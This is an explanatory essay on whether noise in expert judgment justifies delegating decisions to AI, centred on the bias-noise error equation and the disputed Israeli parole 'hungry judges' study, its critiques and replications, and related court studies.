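# Is human judgment noisy enough to justify handing decisions to AI? The evidence examined

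## The argument from noisy judgment to AI delegation

Noise is unwanted variation in judgments that ought to be the same. Judgments are noisy when one judge would sentence an offender to two years in prison and another would sentence the same offender to seven, or when a doctor reads the same scan differently on Monday and on Friday. Bias is the average error of a set of judgments in one direction. *Noise: A Flaw in Human Judgment* (2021), by psychologist Daniel Kahneman, strategy scholar Olivier Sibony and legal scholar Cass Sunstein, popularized the distinction and collects evidence of disagreement in medicine, bail, asylum, insurance, forensic science and other professional work.

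That evidence now figures in a debate about artificial intelligence. Courts in the United States already use statistical tools such as COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, which estimate, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) in *Man and Machine*, how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or to offend again. Researchers have also begun to give mock appeals and mock sentencing cases to large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Some writers conclude from the failings of human experts that machines should do more of the deciding. They rarely set the argument out in full. It has four premises:

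1. Factors with no bearing on the merits of a case, such as hunger or the weather, sway expert decisions.
2. Expert judgments of the same case vary widely, and the variation is error.
3. An AI system would be more consistent than the experts and no less accurate.
4. No cheaper remedy, such as guidelines or a second opinion, would do as well.

Therefore institutions should delegate these decisions to AI, meaning that the system decides and does not merely advise a person who decides.

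Each premise needs its own kind of evidence. A study of court rulings before and after lunch bears on the first. Testing the second requires judgments of the same case from several experts, and some reason to think that their differences are mistakes. The third requires a comparison of experts and machine against a standard that favors neither, and the fourth requires a comparison with the alternatives. The influence of hunger or weather is a reason to believe that expert disagreement is large and arbitrary, though many writers treat it as proof. The conclusion does not strictly depend on it.

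### Bias, noise and total error

*Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, by Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, illustrates bias and noise with teams of friends at a shooting arcade. A team is biased if its shots cluster tightly away from the bull's-eye, and noisy if they scatter around it.

The arithmetic is short. Suppose that a judgment has a true value, such as the eventual cost of an insurance claim. The error of each judgment is its distance above or below that value. Bias is the average of these errors, and noise is their standard deviation, the typical distance of a judgment from the group's own average. Any single error is then the bias plus some departure d from the average, and its square is bias² + 2 × bias × d + d². Across all the judgments the departures average out to zero, so the middle term disappears and leaves:

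mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Kahneman told Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*, that the equation is "completely trivial" but extremely important, because it makes noise as serious a source of error as bias. He suspected that noise is the larger source in many situations.

By the same equation, a perfectly consistent machine can still be a worse judge than a noisy person. If a person's judgments have a bias of 2 and noise of 4, their mean squared error is 4 + 16 = 20, and four-fifths of it comes from noise. A machine with a bias of 5 and no noise has a mean squared error of 25 + 0 = 25. To beat this person, the machine would need a bias below the square root of 20, or about 4.5.

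A noise-free machine can be more accurate than a person when its bias is no worse than the person's. A noise-free copy of the person in the example would keep the bias of 2 and have a mean squared error of 4. Kahneman (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Behavioral Economics"*, relied on a similar finding. Researchers ask clinicians to make many predictions, then fit a simple equation that predicts each clinician's judgments, without using the patients' actual outcomes. The equation predicts those outcomes better than the clinician does. It weighs the facts as the clinician does, but without the noise. This is good evidence that noise harms repeated predictions, but it does not automatically apply to an AI system trained on other data for another target, because such a system has its own bias, which has to be measured.

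Replacing a judge with a machine may also lose information. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write the machine's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age, charges and criminal history. The human prediction is g(X, U, ε), where U stands for information the judge can see but the database lacks, such as signs of remorse, and ε stands for noise from fatigue, demeanor and other weak or irrelevant cues. Replacing the judge removes both U and ε, so whether accuracy rises depends on which mattered more. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) makes a similar distinction in the legal literature between straightforward, rule-based prediction, where algorithms have the advantage, and cases where important variables are missing from the data, where human judgment becomes more valuable.

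All of this assumes a true value. The book acknowledges, in a passage quoted in *Book review* (Hai-Jew, 2023), that the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments," because without a true value it is hard to say what an error is. A prison sentence is such a judgment. Noise in sentencing can still be measured with a noise audit, in which several experts judge the same cases independently and the auditor looks at the spread of their answers, without needing to know the right one. But the spread alone cannot establish the second half of premise 2, that the variation is error.

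*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (Gazal, 2026) compared the sentences that GPT, Gemini and Claude gave in two fictional cases of rape and violence with those of 123 retired judges. The models' sentences varied much less. The study measured accuracy against the judges' average sentence, a benchmark it describes as conservative. According to its published abstract, every model deviated less from that average than the judges did. With this benchmark, the judges' bias as a group is zero by construction. Any leaning they share, such as toward harshness, would count as accuracy, and a model that reproduced it would score well. The result is therefore evidence about the models' consistency and closeness to the typical judge, but it cannot show that their sentences were more just.

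### Level, pattern and occasion noise

Noise has several sources, and they matter here because hunger and heat can account for only some of them. Sunstein (2023), in *Using Algorithms in Governance*, illustrates them with judges who rule on claims for public benefits. Judge Smith is strict and Judge Jones lenient across the board, which is level noise: differences between judges in average severity or leniency. Judge Williams is reluctant to award benefits for depression or anxiety but not for chronic pain, and Judge Johnson is the reverse. Their averages might be identical. This is pattern noise, differences between judges in how they respond to particular kinds of case. And a single judge may be strict when tired and generous when cheerful. That is occasion noise, variation in one person's judgment of the same case from one time to another. Like bias and noise, the components add up as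 squares:

noise² = level noise² + pattern noise² + occasion noise²

To illustrate the split, suppose Judge A gives six years for a robbery and eight for a fraud, while Judge B gives two years for the robbery and eight for the fraud. A's average is seven years and B's is five, so each is one year from the overall average of six, and the squared level noise is 1. A is four years harsher on the robbery and no harsher on the fraud, whereas a difference in severity alone would make A two years harsher on both. This leaves a remainder of plus or minus one year in each of the four sentences. The remainders sum to zero for each judge and each case, but squaring them prevents them from canceling out, and their average square is also 1. Adding this to the squared level noise gives 2, which is the average of the variances for the robbery (4) and the fraud (0).

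An audit in which each judge sees each case once cannot separate pattern noise from occasion noise. A's extra severity toward the robber might reflect a settled conviction or a bad morning. To distinguish them, a researcher has to show the same person the same case twice. This is difficult because, according to a passage Hai-Jew quotes from the book, people who recognize a case tend to repeat their earlier answer to save effort and stay consistent.

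An extraneous influence, a factor that affects a decision but has no bearing on its merits, usually belongs under occasion noise, because influences such as hunger and hot weather come and go. Such an influence can be real but trivial. If one pushes a judge's ratings up by half a point on half of all days and down by half a point on the rest, it contributes 0.25 to squared noise. If the judge's total noise is 4, squared noise is 16, and removing the influence would leave more than 98 percent of it. A researcher with enough rulings could still detect the effect beyond reasonable doubt. Premise 1 would then be true of this judge but would provide almost no evidence about premise 2.

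Some irrelevant factors sway judgments without causing disagreement. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) builds on an earlier experiment in which 31 US federal judges decided a simulated war-crimes appeal. The judges were more likely to side with a defendant whom the case file portrayed sympathetically, although sympathy had no legal relevance. To the extent that sympathy sways judges equally, the error is a bias, which a noise audit would miss because it measures only disagreement.

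Judgments can also be noisy without any extraneous influence. Two judges who are rested, fed and consistent in their own decisions can still sentence drug offenders very differently because they hold different views about drugs. This disagreement is level or pattern noise. Kahneman's book does discuss mood, fatigue and weather, but he told Nesterak that the noise he and his co-authors mainly had in mind is "variability across individuals," as distinct from variation within one person. The book's central claim therefore depends little on whether the studies of hungry judges are right.

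### Who makes the argument, and how far they take it

Kahneman made the boldest case for delegation at a conference in September 2017, in remarks published two years later. "You should replace humans by algorithms whenever possible," he said. He argued that people are so noisy that even a mediocre algorithm can do better just by removing the noise. Where replacement is impossible, he thought institutions should make people imitate an algorithm by imposing regular procedures on them.

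He was more guarded when the book appeared. He told Nesterak that for simple judgments, an organization may ask whether it needs a person at all, and he cited the Apgar score, a short checklist for the health of newborns, as a rule that almost eliminates noise among physicians. But he said that "a simple rule will not do" for underwriters and judges, and recommended what the book calls decision hygiene, procedures such as assessing each aspect of a case separately before forming an overall view. "Our attempt is to maintain human judgment and reduce noise," he said. The book describes statistical models as "consistently better than people, but not much better," in a sentence that Hai-Jew quotes.

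Sunstein has taken the point about algorithms further than his co-authors did in the book. "Algorithms give the same answer every time, so they cannot be noisy," he said in the 2023 interview, but he added that they might be biased or make big mistakes. *Governing by Algorithm?* (2022) argues that algorithms prevent unequal treatment and reduce errors by eliminating noise, but warns that they can "encode or perpetuate discrimination" present in their data or in the thing they predict. *The Use of Algorithms in Society* (2023) makes the stronger claim that algorithms are likely to improve accuracy across many settings because they reduce bias as well as noise. Premise 3 needs this stronger claim, which covers both terms of the equation. Sunstein's test for adopting algorithms is whether they lower the combined costs of errors and of making decisions. In *We have a lot of phobias around algorithms*,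 he says that they sometimes outperform people "terrifically well" and sometimes do not.

The claim that algorithms cannot be noisy fits a fixed formula, which gives the same score for the same inputs, but it fits language models less well. Posner and Saran draw this contrast between the model they tested and the statistical model in a well-known study of bail, which makes deterministic predictions from a defendant's record. Much of the evidence behind the argument comes from deterministic models like the one in the bail study, while much of the current interest is in language models.

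The "hungry judges" study figures much more prominently in writing on AI and law. In 2011 Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso reported that favorable rulings in Israeli parole hearings became rarer as a meal break approached. Critics attribute this pattern to the order of the cases. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives* (2022), the legal scholar Konstantin Chatziathanasiou examined how the legal literature uses the study, which had 1,415 Google Scholar citations across all fields by October 2021. He found it in journal articles about robot judges and criminal-justice algorithms, policy papers (including one on the New Zealand government's use of AI) and opinion pieces, often enough to call it part of an "AI lore." He names two authors in this literature who also reported the criticisms.

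In most of these works, he says, the parole study is used to answer critics who object that algorithms may be biased against certain groups. The defender replies that people are no better. He quotes the economist Jennifer Doleac, who wrote in 2017 that the discussion of biased algorithms misses an important point: "Judges' decisions are affected by factors such as whether they're hungry." The reply has some force, since a flawed tool can still improve on a flawed judge. But hunger is mostly a source of occasion noise, so the defender is comparing a machine's bias with a person's noise without giving the size of either. A machine with a bias of 3 would be more accurate than the person in the example above, but one with a bias of 5 would be less accurate.

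Journalists have also treated noisy human judgment as a reason to use AI. Mind Matters (2020) quoted Stephanie Condon's report on a conference about AI in the courts, where panelists thought it might not be particularly hard to build a system that gets better results than humans. Condon illustrated this with the parole study, which did not compare human decisions with a machine's.

Few of the writers whom Chatziathanasiou surveys want to abolish judges. Some propose that AI could help judges notice and counteract their own biases, and he acknowledges that quite a few also discuss the risks. He accepts that judges can be biased and that computer aids may be useful, but he objects that the parole study cannot support the argument built on it, and that a selective account of a problem can make a favored remedy look necessary. In 2018 the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland used the same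 study for a quite different purpose, citing it on Facebook in support of putting judges on a diet so that they would punish criminals more severely.

### Advice, override and full delegation

The argument's conclusion can also be weaker or stronger. With AI advice, the system supplies a score or recommendation and a person decides every case. With an AI decision subject to human override, the system's ruling takes effect unless a person changes it. With full delegation, nobody can change the result in an individual case, though people may still design and audit the system. Sunstein distinguishes algorithms as "advisors" from algorithms as "deciders" and observes that the second role is more controversial.

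Most proposals stop short of full delegation. In the courts that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed, a human still makes the final decision. According to The Nation (2026), even the AI enthusiasts it attacks say the technology should never fully replace human judges. Posner and Saran began their study hoping that language models might become "cheap, accurate, and tireless adjudicators." GPT-4o, the main model they tested, followed precedent and ignored the defendant's appeal to sympathy. Law students had done the same in the same experiment, but federal judges had not. Posner and Saran don't conclude that the model did better than the judges. They argue that there is no objective standard for saying who decided better, and that a judge's willingness to depart from a rule that would produce a bad result may be a strength. They can imagine AI deciding some low-stakes disputes in which rules apply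 mechanically, with human judges able to review and override its decisions.

How much noise an institution can remove depends on whether AI advises its decision-makers or decides for them. A judge may follow a tool's advice one day and disregard it the next, so rulings can be inconsistent even when the tool is perfectly consistent. Full delegation would end that variation, but it would also lose whatever the judge knew and the system did not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi therefore separate three questions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than people do, and what happens to decisions when people use it. A tool that outperforms judges when tested on its own may still fail to improve their rulings.

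*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines whether judges improve on an algorithm's bail recommendations in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges see a recommendation to release or detain each defendant, and they often override it. The paper compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that leniency is not mistaken for poor prediction. On average, overrides raised pretrial misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests, by 2.4 percentage points. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. The other 10 percent did better, apparently because they made good use of information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they reported putting more weight than their colleagues on defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The case for deferring to the algorithm is therefore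 strong for most of these judges, but a court that banned all overrides would lose the improvements that the 10 percent made on the algorithm's decisions.

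## The Israeli parole study and the order of cases

The evidence about hungry judges comes from 1,112 rulings by two Israeli parole boards, which together handled about 40 percent of the country's parole requests. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) covers rulings from 50 days of hearings over ten months. Eight judges, with more than 22 years' experience on average, made the rulings, each with advice from a criminologist and a social worker. In 78 percent of the cases, a prisoner was asking for parole. The rest were requests to change the terms of parole or imprisonment, for example by removing a tracking device.

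A judge ruled on 14 to 35 cases a day and spent about six minutes on each. Two food breaks, a snack around ten in the morning and lunch around one, divided the day into three sessions. At the start of a session, the judges ruled in favor of about 65 percent of prisoners. The rate fell steadily to nearly zero during the session and returned to about 65 percent after a break. Each of the eight judges ruled in prisoners' favor more often in the first three cases of a session than in the last three.

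The figure of nearly zero is based on few rulings. Sessions before the snack or lunch ran from 2 to 28 cases, and only the longest reached the later positions, so the published graph leaves out the last 5 percent of cases in each session. In a supplement, Danziger and colleagues report that the fall shrinks from about 65 percentage points to about 45 when they analyze only 80 percent of each session's cases. They also compared men with similar records. Among those with a rehabilitation plan and no previous imprisonment, between 52 and 63 percent of those in the first three cases succeeded, depending on time served, compared with between 9 and 27 percent of those in the last three. Some of these groups had fewer than 20 prisoners.

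Danziger and colleagues suggested that the judges suffered from decision fatigue, the supposed drift toward easier or default choices after many decisions. For a parole judge, the default is to keep the prisoner in prison. Refusing parole also appeared to take less work. Favorable rulings took an average of 7.4 minutes and had written verdicts averaging 90 words, compared with 5.2 minutes and 47 words for unfavorable ones.

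"Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions" does not claim to show that hunger was responsible for the pattern in the rulings. The judges ate and rested in the same breaks, and nobody measured their mood or mental energy. When the analysis included both the minutes and the number of cases since the last break, only the number of cases predicted the rulings. This is slight evidence against hunger, which should grow with time, but the two measures rose together so closely that the comparison is only suggestive.

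### Why the order has to be unrelated to merit

Inferring a judge's state of mind from a prisoner's place in the queue works only if the mix of strong and weak requests is the same at every position. Suppose that judges grant 60 percent of strong requests and 20 percent of weak ones at any hour of the day. If 90 percent of the first requests are strong but only 10 percent of the last ones are, the approval rate will fall from 56 percent to 24 percent even though no judge has become tired or hungry. The strength of the request is a confound, a third factor that produces a correlation mistaken for cause and effect.

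Danziger and colleagues had not randomized the order of cases, so they had to argue that the boards' procedures made it roughly random. The judge chose when to take a break, but learned the details of a case from a clerk only when the prisoner appeared. With rare exceptions, the order depended on when the prisoners' lawyers arrived. The lawyers waited in a room from which they could not see the hearings and left through a different door, so they could not learn that going after a break helped. In a survey, none of 23 lawyers named position in the queue as an influence on the judge. Of 16 board members, 15 believed that order made no difference, and the other thought that a prisoner's chances improved as a session went on.

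The case files also showed that the first three and last three prisoners in a session had almost the same number of previous imprisonments (1.91 and 1.95 on average), and that about 98 percent of each group had a rehabilitation plan. The first three had committed slightly more serious crimes, which should have hurt their chances. Any confound would therefore have to be something the researchers had not recorded.

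### Lawyers, prisons and deferrals

Within months, Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard proposed several such factors in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* (2011), a letter to the same journal. They examined the original data, collected 227 further decisions and interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge. According to their interviews, the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and start on another prison afterward. Within a session, prisoners without a lawyer usually went last. Lawyers with several clients decided the order in which to present them, and might well have begun with the strongest.

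In their data, prisoners with a lawyer succeeded 35 percent of the time and those without one 15 percent of the time. This difference could explain part of the decline but not all of it, because the approval rate would fall by only 20 points even if every prisoner at the start of a session had a lawyer and every prisoner at the end had none. Lawyers who put their best cases first could also add to the decline, but nobody has measured by how much.

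Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also objected to the way the study counted deferrals. It recorded 64 percent of requests as refused, but in nearly half of those cases the judges had only postponed the matter, typically for about a month, so deferrals made up about 31 percent of all rulings. Danziger and colleagues counted them as refusals because the prisoner stayed in prison in the meantime. When Weinshall-Margel and Shapard excluded deferrals, the approval rate still fell steeply, from 75 percent to 42 percent, though a prisoner had a fair chance of release even at the lower rate. But excluding deferrals could hide some of the effect of fatigue, since a tired judge might put off a decision.

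Danziger and colleagues replied that they saw no reason to change their conclusion. Chatziathanasiou, the legal scholar who traced the study's use in writing on AI, finds the reply inconclusive. The researchers denied that the order of cases depended on the prison, but they had data on the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days. They argued that the order instead followed the arrival of the lawyers, which makes it even more important to know what the lawyers were doing. They wrote that cases in which one lawyer had several clients were too rare to matter. They also added legal representation to their statistical analysis and reported that the decline persisted, but they left out what readers most needed to know, which was how much smaller it became.

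### A simulated judge who never tires

A second line of criticism accepts that the cases arrived in random order. It concerns the judge's choice of when to stop. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, simulated a judge who decides every case correctly and never gets tired, but who dislikes starting a long case just before a break. The simulation has four steps:

1. Generate 10,000 cases in random order, of which 36 percent deserve a favorable ruling. This matches the approval rate in the parole data.
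2. Give each case a duration. Favorable cases take about two minutes longer on average, as they did in the parole data, with random variation around both averages.
3. Let the judge work through the cases with a limit of 60 minutes per session. If the next case would run past the limit, she takes her break, and that case becomes the first of the next session.
4. Calculate the approval rate at each position in the session, as Danziger and colleagues did.

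The simulated approval rate started at about 45 percent and fell toward zero by the end of the session, much like the approval rate of the parole boards.

The reason is easiest to see in the last few minutes before a break. A judge with 15 minutes left can start almost any case, but with five minutes left, only 12 percent of favorable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46 percent of unfavorable ones. Out of 100 cases that might come up at that point, 36 would be favorable and 64 unfavorable. About 4.3 of the favorable cases and 29.4 of the unfavorable ones would fit. If the judge hears another case before the break, the chance that it is favorable is therefore 4.3 out of 33.7, or 13 percent, although 36 percent of all cases are favorable.

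Of the cases that do not fit in the remaining time, 31.7 are favorable and 34.6 are unfavorable, so a case that the judge holds over to open the next session is favorable 48 percent of the time. Holding cases over lowers the approval rate before the break and raises it afterward. Because some sessions run out of time at the seventh case and others at the twelfth, the average rate declines over many positions rather than dropping only at the last one.

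This account requires the judge to guess how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues had written that the judges knew nothing about it in advance. Glöckner answered that rough cues would be enough, such as the amount of paperwork, the type of request or the presence of a lawyer, and that the judge would not need to foresee her ruling. He also simulated a judge with no foresight, who stops only after a case has run over the limit. This alone produced no decline, but a fall of roughly 15 points appeared when he left out the last 5 percent of each session's cases, as the original graph did, and allowed a slight correlation between consecutive rulings. Leaving out the final cases tends to remove the one that ran over the limit, which is more likely to be long and therefore more likely to be favorable.

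Glöckner's simulated sessions opened at about 45 percent approval, while the real ones opened at 65 percent. The real rate was high even at the start of the day, when there should be few cases left over from an earlier session. Given the doubt about foresight, he estimated that time management could account for a fall of between 15 and 45 percentage points. The simulation shows that an innocent process could have produced much of the pattern. He could not test whether the Israeli judges really managed their time this way, because the people who supplied the parole data did not allow the study's researchers to share it with him.

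### Is the effect too large to be true?

Glöckner also converted the decline into Cohen's d, the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them. A fall from 65 percent to 5 percent lowers the odds of a favorable ruling from 65:35 to 5:95, a factor of about 35. Dividing the natural logarithm of 35 (about 3.56) by π/√3 (about 1.81) gives a d of 1.96. By convention, a d above 0.8 is large, and a d of 2 is about the difference in height between young men and young women in the Netherlands. Laboratory experiments on mental fatigue had found effects close to zero.

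The psychologist Daniel Lakens, as Chatziathanasiou recounts, concluded that the result should be dismissed because no psychological mechanism could produce such an effect. If hunger were this powerful, he wrote, "our society would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45," or would long ago have organized itself around the problem. People would have noticed without a study. He also found it odd that the judges were most generous right after lunch, when attention usually fades.

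This argument is persuasive against hunger as the sole cause, but it is a weaker reason to discard the data. Hunger, fatigue, lawyers and time management together may produce an effect that is too large for hunger alone. The d of 1.96 also comes from the two most extreme points on the graph, and the lower one rests on the fewest cases. When deferrals are excluded, the remaining fall from 75 percent to 42 percent corresponds to a d of about 0.8.

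This d is also hard to compare with one from a laboratory, because Cohen's d measures a change against the spread of whatever is being judged. Suppose that a judge scores each request out of 100 and grants those above a threshold. To cut approvals from 65 percent to 5 percent, she has to raise the threshold by about two standard deviations. That is 40 points if the scores have a standard deviation of 20, but only 10 points if most requests are alike and the standard deviation is 5. A modest change in strictness can thus reverse a large share of rulings when many cases are close to the threshold. Nobody knows how close these prisoners' cases were, although the judges did distinguish between them, for example by ruling less often in favor of prisoners with more previous imprisonments.

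The claim that people would have noticed is also uncertain. Fifteen of the 16 board members in the survey saw no connection between order and outcome, although some of them attended the hearings as their job. Danziger and colleagues thought the members might have missed it because in most sessions the approval rate did not fall to zero. This explanation is plausible, but it implies that the famous curve exaggerates what usually happened.

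### Testing the depletion theory

Kahneman, who edited the paper for the journal, had fewer doubts about the cause. He wrote in *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) that "tired and hungry judges tend to fall back on the easier default position." In *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion* (2019), Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta quote this passage as an example of readers taking the study as evidence of fatigue, although its authors had never tested that explanation. The three obtained the original data and tested the fatigue explanation themselves, assuming for the test that the order of cases was random.

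According to the theory, decisions draw on a limited mental resource, and departing from the status quo uses more of it than leaving things alone. If so, parole approvals should become rarer during a session and recover after a break. A judge who has just granted several requests should also be more depleted than one who has just refused several, and so less likely to grant the next.

The first two predictions hold in the combined data, but the third fails. In Daljord and colleagues' statistical model, each extra case in a session multiplied the odds of approval by about 0.66, and each earlier approval multiplied them by about 1.4. After an approval these effects nearly cancel, so the odds for the next prisoner are only about 6 percent lower. After a refusal the odds drop by about a third. According to the theory, approvals should be more tiring than refusals, so the larger drop should follow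 approvals.

Danziger and colleagues had seen a similar result in their own analysis. They used it to argue that judges did not have a daily quota of approvals, but did not discuss what it meant for depletion.

Part of the result may be a statistical artifact. If approvals decline slowly for one judge and quickly for another, the first judge will have granted more requests by mid-session and will also be more likely to grant the next one. A model that assumes the same rate of decline for both will then overestimate the influence of earlier approvals. Daljord and colleagues therefore also estimated the effects separately for each judge. The average influence of past approvals fell by about half but was still positive. It was clearly positive for two judges and clearly negative for none. Only one of the eight could be said to fit all three predictions, and another showed no sign of a decline.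 Most of these individual results are imprecise because there were so few rulings per judge.

Similar rulings would also tend to come in runs if similar cases arrived in batches, for instance because a lawyer presented several clients in a row or a group of prisoners came from the same prison. Daljord and colleagues found no sign of this in the recorded characteristics of the cases, but acknowledged that they could not test the assumption of random order directly.

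They did not rule out a looser version of the fatigue theory. Hearing cases may be tiring whichever way the judge rules, and a tired judge may rely more on first impressions. But as they pointed out, this version could explain a rise in approvals as easily as a fall. The test did not rule it out mainly because the theory predicts so little.

### New rulings from the same setting

The best evidence on whether the decline was real comes from *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism* (Meier, Levav and colleagues, 2025), which two of the original authors co-wrote. The team collected new data from the same setting, using case files from 2005, 2006 and 2008. They began with 2,360 cases. After removing postponements, agreements reached in advance, requests other than new parole applications, and cases with missing or unsuitable records, they had 804 rulings from 82 days.

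The approval rate again fell during a session, but from about 60 percent to about 30 percent, an effect size (d) of roughly 0.7. In the raw data, a prisoner's chance of parole fell by 2.1 percentage points with each later position. Adjusting for the judge, the session, the day of the week, the prisoner's record and the presence of a lawyer reduced this to 1.4 points. By that estimate, the tenth prisoner in a session was about 12 points less likely to get parole than the first. The estimate is precise enough that random variation is unlikely to explain the decline.

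Meier and colleagues suggest that they found a smaller decline than the original 2011 study because they kept the last 5 percent of each session. The treatment of deferrals is another likely reason. Meier and colleagues left out 779 deferred cases, while the original study counted deferrals as refusals. Deferrals became more common later in the session, so counting them as refusals makes the decline steeper. The new decline of about 30 points is close to the 33 points that Weinshall-Margel and Shapard found when they excluded deferrals in 2011.

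The critics were right that legal representation varied with the order of cases. Daljord and colleagues describe the 2011 reply as having found no systematic pattern in representation, but the new data contain one. The first three prisoners in a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than those who came later. Judges released 73 percent of prisoners with a lawyer and 46 percent of those without. Multiplying the two gaps suggests that lawyers account for less than 5 points of the advantage of going early. An advantage of about 12 points remained after adjusting for lawyers and the other recorded factors. Release rates also declined within each group, by 1.7 points per position for prisoners with a lawyer and 1.3 points for those without. Adjusting for the prison of origin made little difference. Representation and prison can therefore explain only a modest part of the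 pattern.

The tests of Glöckner's explanation are less decisive. If judges postponed long cases until after a break, cases should be longer at the start of a session. Meier and colleagues found no such trend, but their estimate is imprecise. It is compatible with cases becoming about three minutes shorter or longer over ten positions, and in the original data favorable rulings took only two minutes more than unfavorable ones.

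Removing the ends of the sessions is a better test, because time management should matter most there. Without the last three cases, the effect of each position fell from 1.4 points to 0.9, and without the last five minutes of each session it fell to 1.0. Meier and colleagues read these results as evidence against Glöckner, since the effect did not disappear. But it shrank by about a third, as one would expect if time management caused some of the decline. The estimates are too uncertain to show how much.

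A more serious doubt concerns differences between prisoners that the files do not record. There are now three accounts of how the boards ordered their cases. The 2011 paper said that the order depended on when lawyers arrived, while the critics' interviewees said that it depended on the prisoner's prison and whether the prisoner had a lawyer. Officials told Meier and colleagues that the prison service had set the order at random, though late vans and lawyers sometimes changed it. If the order was random, it is hard to explain why prisoners heard early were so much more likely to have a lawyer. But Meier and colleagues found no such imbalance in the other 11 characteristics they checked. They calculate that unrecorded differences would have to matter more than three times as much as recorded ones to explain the whole effect. How reassuring this is depends on how much the records cover. They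 include the prisoner's offense, previous imprisonments and behavior in prison, but not pending charges or what was said at the hearing.

The results on reoffending give some reason for caution. The paper mainly studied whether early release makes prisoners more or less likely to return to prison, using position in the queue as a natural experiment. Prisoners who appeared later were less likely to be released and more likely to return. If order affected reoffending only through the parole decision, these figures imply that release lowered a prisoner's chance of returning by 64 percentage points, yet only 50 percent of the prisoners who served their full term returned.

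An effect that large is possible only among an unusual group of prisoners, whose release depended on their place in the queue and most of whom would otherwise have returned to prison. Meier and colleagues think such borderline prisoners may have benefited more than others. The margin of error is also wide, so the true effect could be much smaller. But the same pattern would arise if the later prisoners were worse risks in ways the files did not record, in which case some of the judges' severity toward them was justified.

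The new study therefore makes it hard to argue that the decline was a fluke of 50 unusual days or just a by-product of legal representation. But it is a partial replication by researchers with a stake in the original finding, and confidentiality rules prevent them from sharing the data. It also does not identify the cause. Meier and colleagues mention fatigue, mood and hunger as possible causes, and say that which one is right does not matter for their purposes.

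The argument about AI depends on the size of the effect as well as its existence. In the new data, position in the queue alone accounts for 4 percent of the variation in parole decisions. Queue position, the recorded facts of the case, the identity of the judge and the other controls together account for 46 percent. Much of the variation reflects real differences between prisoners, so the 4 percent is a share of all variation, not of noise alone. Still, it is far smaller than it would be if meal breaks decided who gets parole.

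The remedy depends on why approvals fell during each session. If the judges were tired, regular breaks might help, and Meier and colleagues suggest making them mandatory. If lawyers were presenting the clients with the strongest cases first, breaks would not change the pattern, and even an AI system that judged every request perfectly on its merits would approve fewer prisoners toward the end of the session.

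## Tests of fatigue and hunger in other courts and in clinics

If fatigue or hunger caused the fall in parole approvals, a similar fall should appear wherever people decide dozens of cases a day, and it should reverse after a meal.

*Pretrial release judgments and decision fatigue* (Shroff and Vamvourellis, 2022) is the largest direct test in a court. It analyzed 96,318 arraignments, the first hearings after an arrest, held by 41 judges between 2010 and 2015 in a big American city that the researchers are not allowed to name. The judges released 58 percent of defendants without conditions and set bail for most of the rest. Few of those given bail could pay it at once, so most were jailed. Each judge worked an eight-hour shift with one scheduled break, for lunch or dinner, and heard cases roughly in the order of arrest.

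Release rates fell by almost 20 percentage points between 9 and 11 a.m., which resembled the Israeli pattern, but the mix of cases also changed over those hours, including the shares of felonies and of defendants with a public lawyer. Shroff and Vamvourellis adjusted for the charge, the defendant's record, the type of lawyer, the courtroom and the judge. After these adjustments, the release rate still fell by about 6 points both between 10 a.m. and lunch at 1 p.m. and between 6 p.m. and dinner. It stayed flat after both meals.

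Lunch made no visible difference to release rates. The rate was 0.5 percentage points higher in the half hour after lunch than in the half hour before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to 3 points. This comparison is more trustworthy than a trend over a whole morning because defendants on either side of the break had similar charges and records, and judges did not know the next cases in advance. If judges had still been tired after a break of more than an hour, release rates should have kept falling through the afternoon.

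Shroff and Vamvourellis also checked whether judges agreed with prosecutors more often as a session went on, since agreeing might be the easy choice. They found no such trend in 39,157 cases with a recorded prosecution request. But agreeing is a doubtful default, since judges released more than 40 percent of defendants without conditions even when prosecutors asked for bail.

Release rates depended far more on which judge heard a case than on when it was heard. For cases with identical recorded characteristics, the standard deviation of release rates between judges was almost 10 percentage points. A steady 6-point decline over a session produces a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. Even if fatigue caused the whole decline, it would add about 3 to squared noise, compared with nearly 100 from differences between judges.

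### Traffic court and bail hearings

In *The Effects of Decision Fatigue on Judicial Behavior*, Hemrajani and Hobert (2024) found a larger decline in Pulaski County, Arkansas. They collected the traffic cases that the county's courts closed in 2019 and 2020. Most drivers paid without a hearing, but 16,513 charges came before a judge. At a traffic arraignment, the driver enters a plea, and the judge may drop a minor charge, such as a seat-belt violation that accompanies a more serious charge. Letting the charge stand takes less thought, because judges generally accept the officer's account at this stage.

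The dismissal rate at arraignments fell from around 30 percent at the start of a session to under 18 percent at its end, or about 3 percentage points an hour, with other recorded factors held constant. Fines did not change with the time of the hearing.

Trials showed no significant decline either, as Hemrajani and Hobert had expected. But only 1,793 charges went to trial, about an eighth as many as came up at arraignments. Other things being equal, this makes the margin of error nearly three times as wide. The trial result is therefore weak evidence that longer deliberation protects judges from fatigue.

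The court calls drivers in the order in which clerks process them, though court staff told Hemrajani and Hobert that the order of cases was random. If clerks process people as they arrive, punctual drivers go first, and they may also be better prepared or more polite. The data include no measure of preparation or politeness. Hemrajani and Hobert controlled for the type of offense, the judge, the number of charges and whether the driver had a lawyer, but they accept that their data cannot identify the cause.

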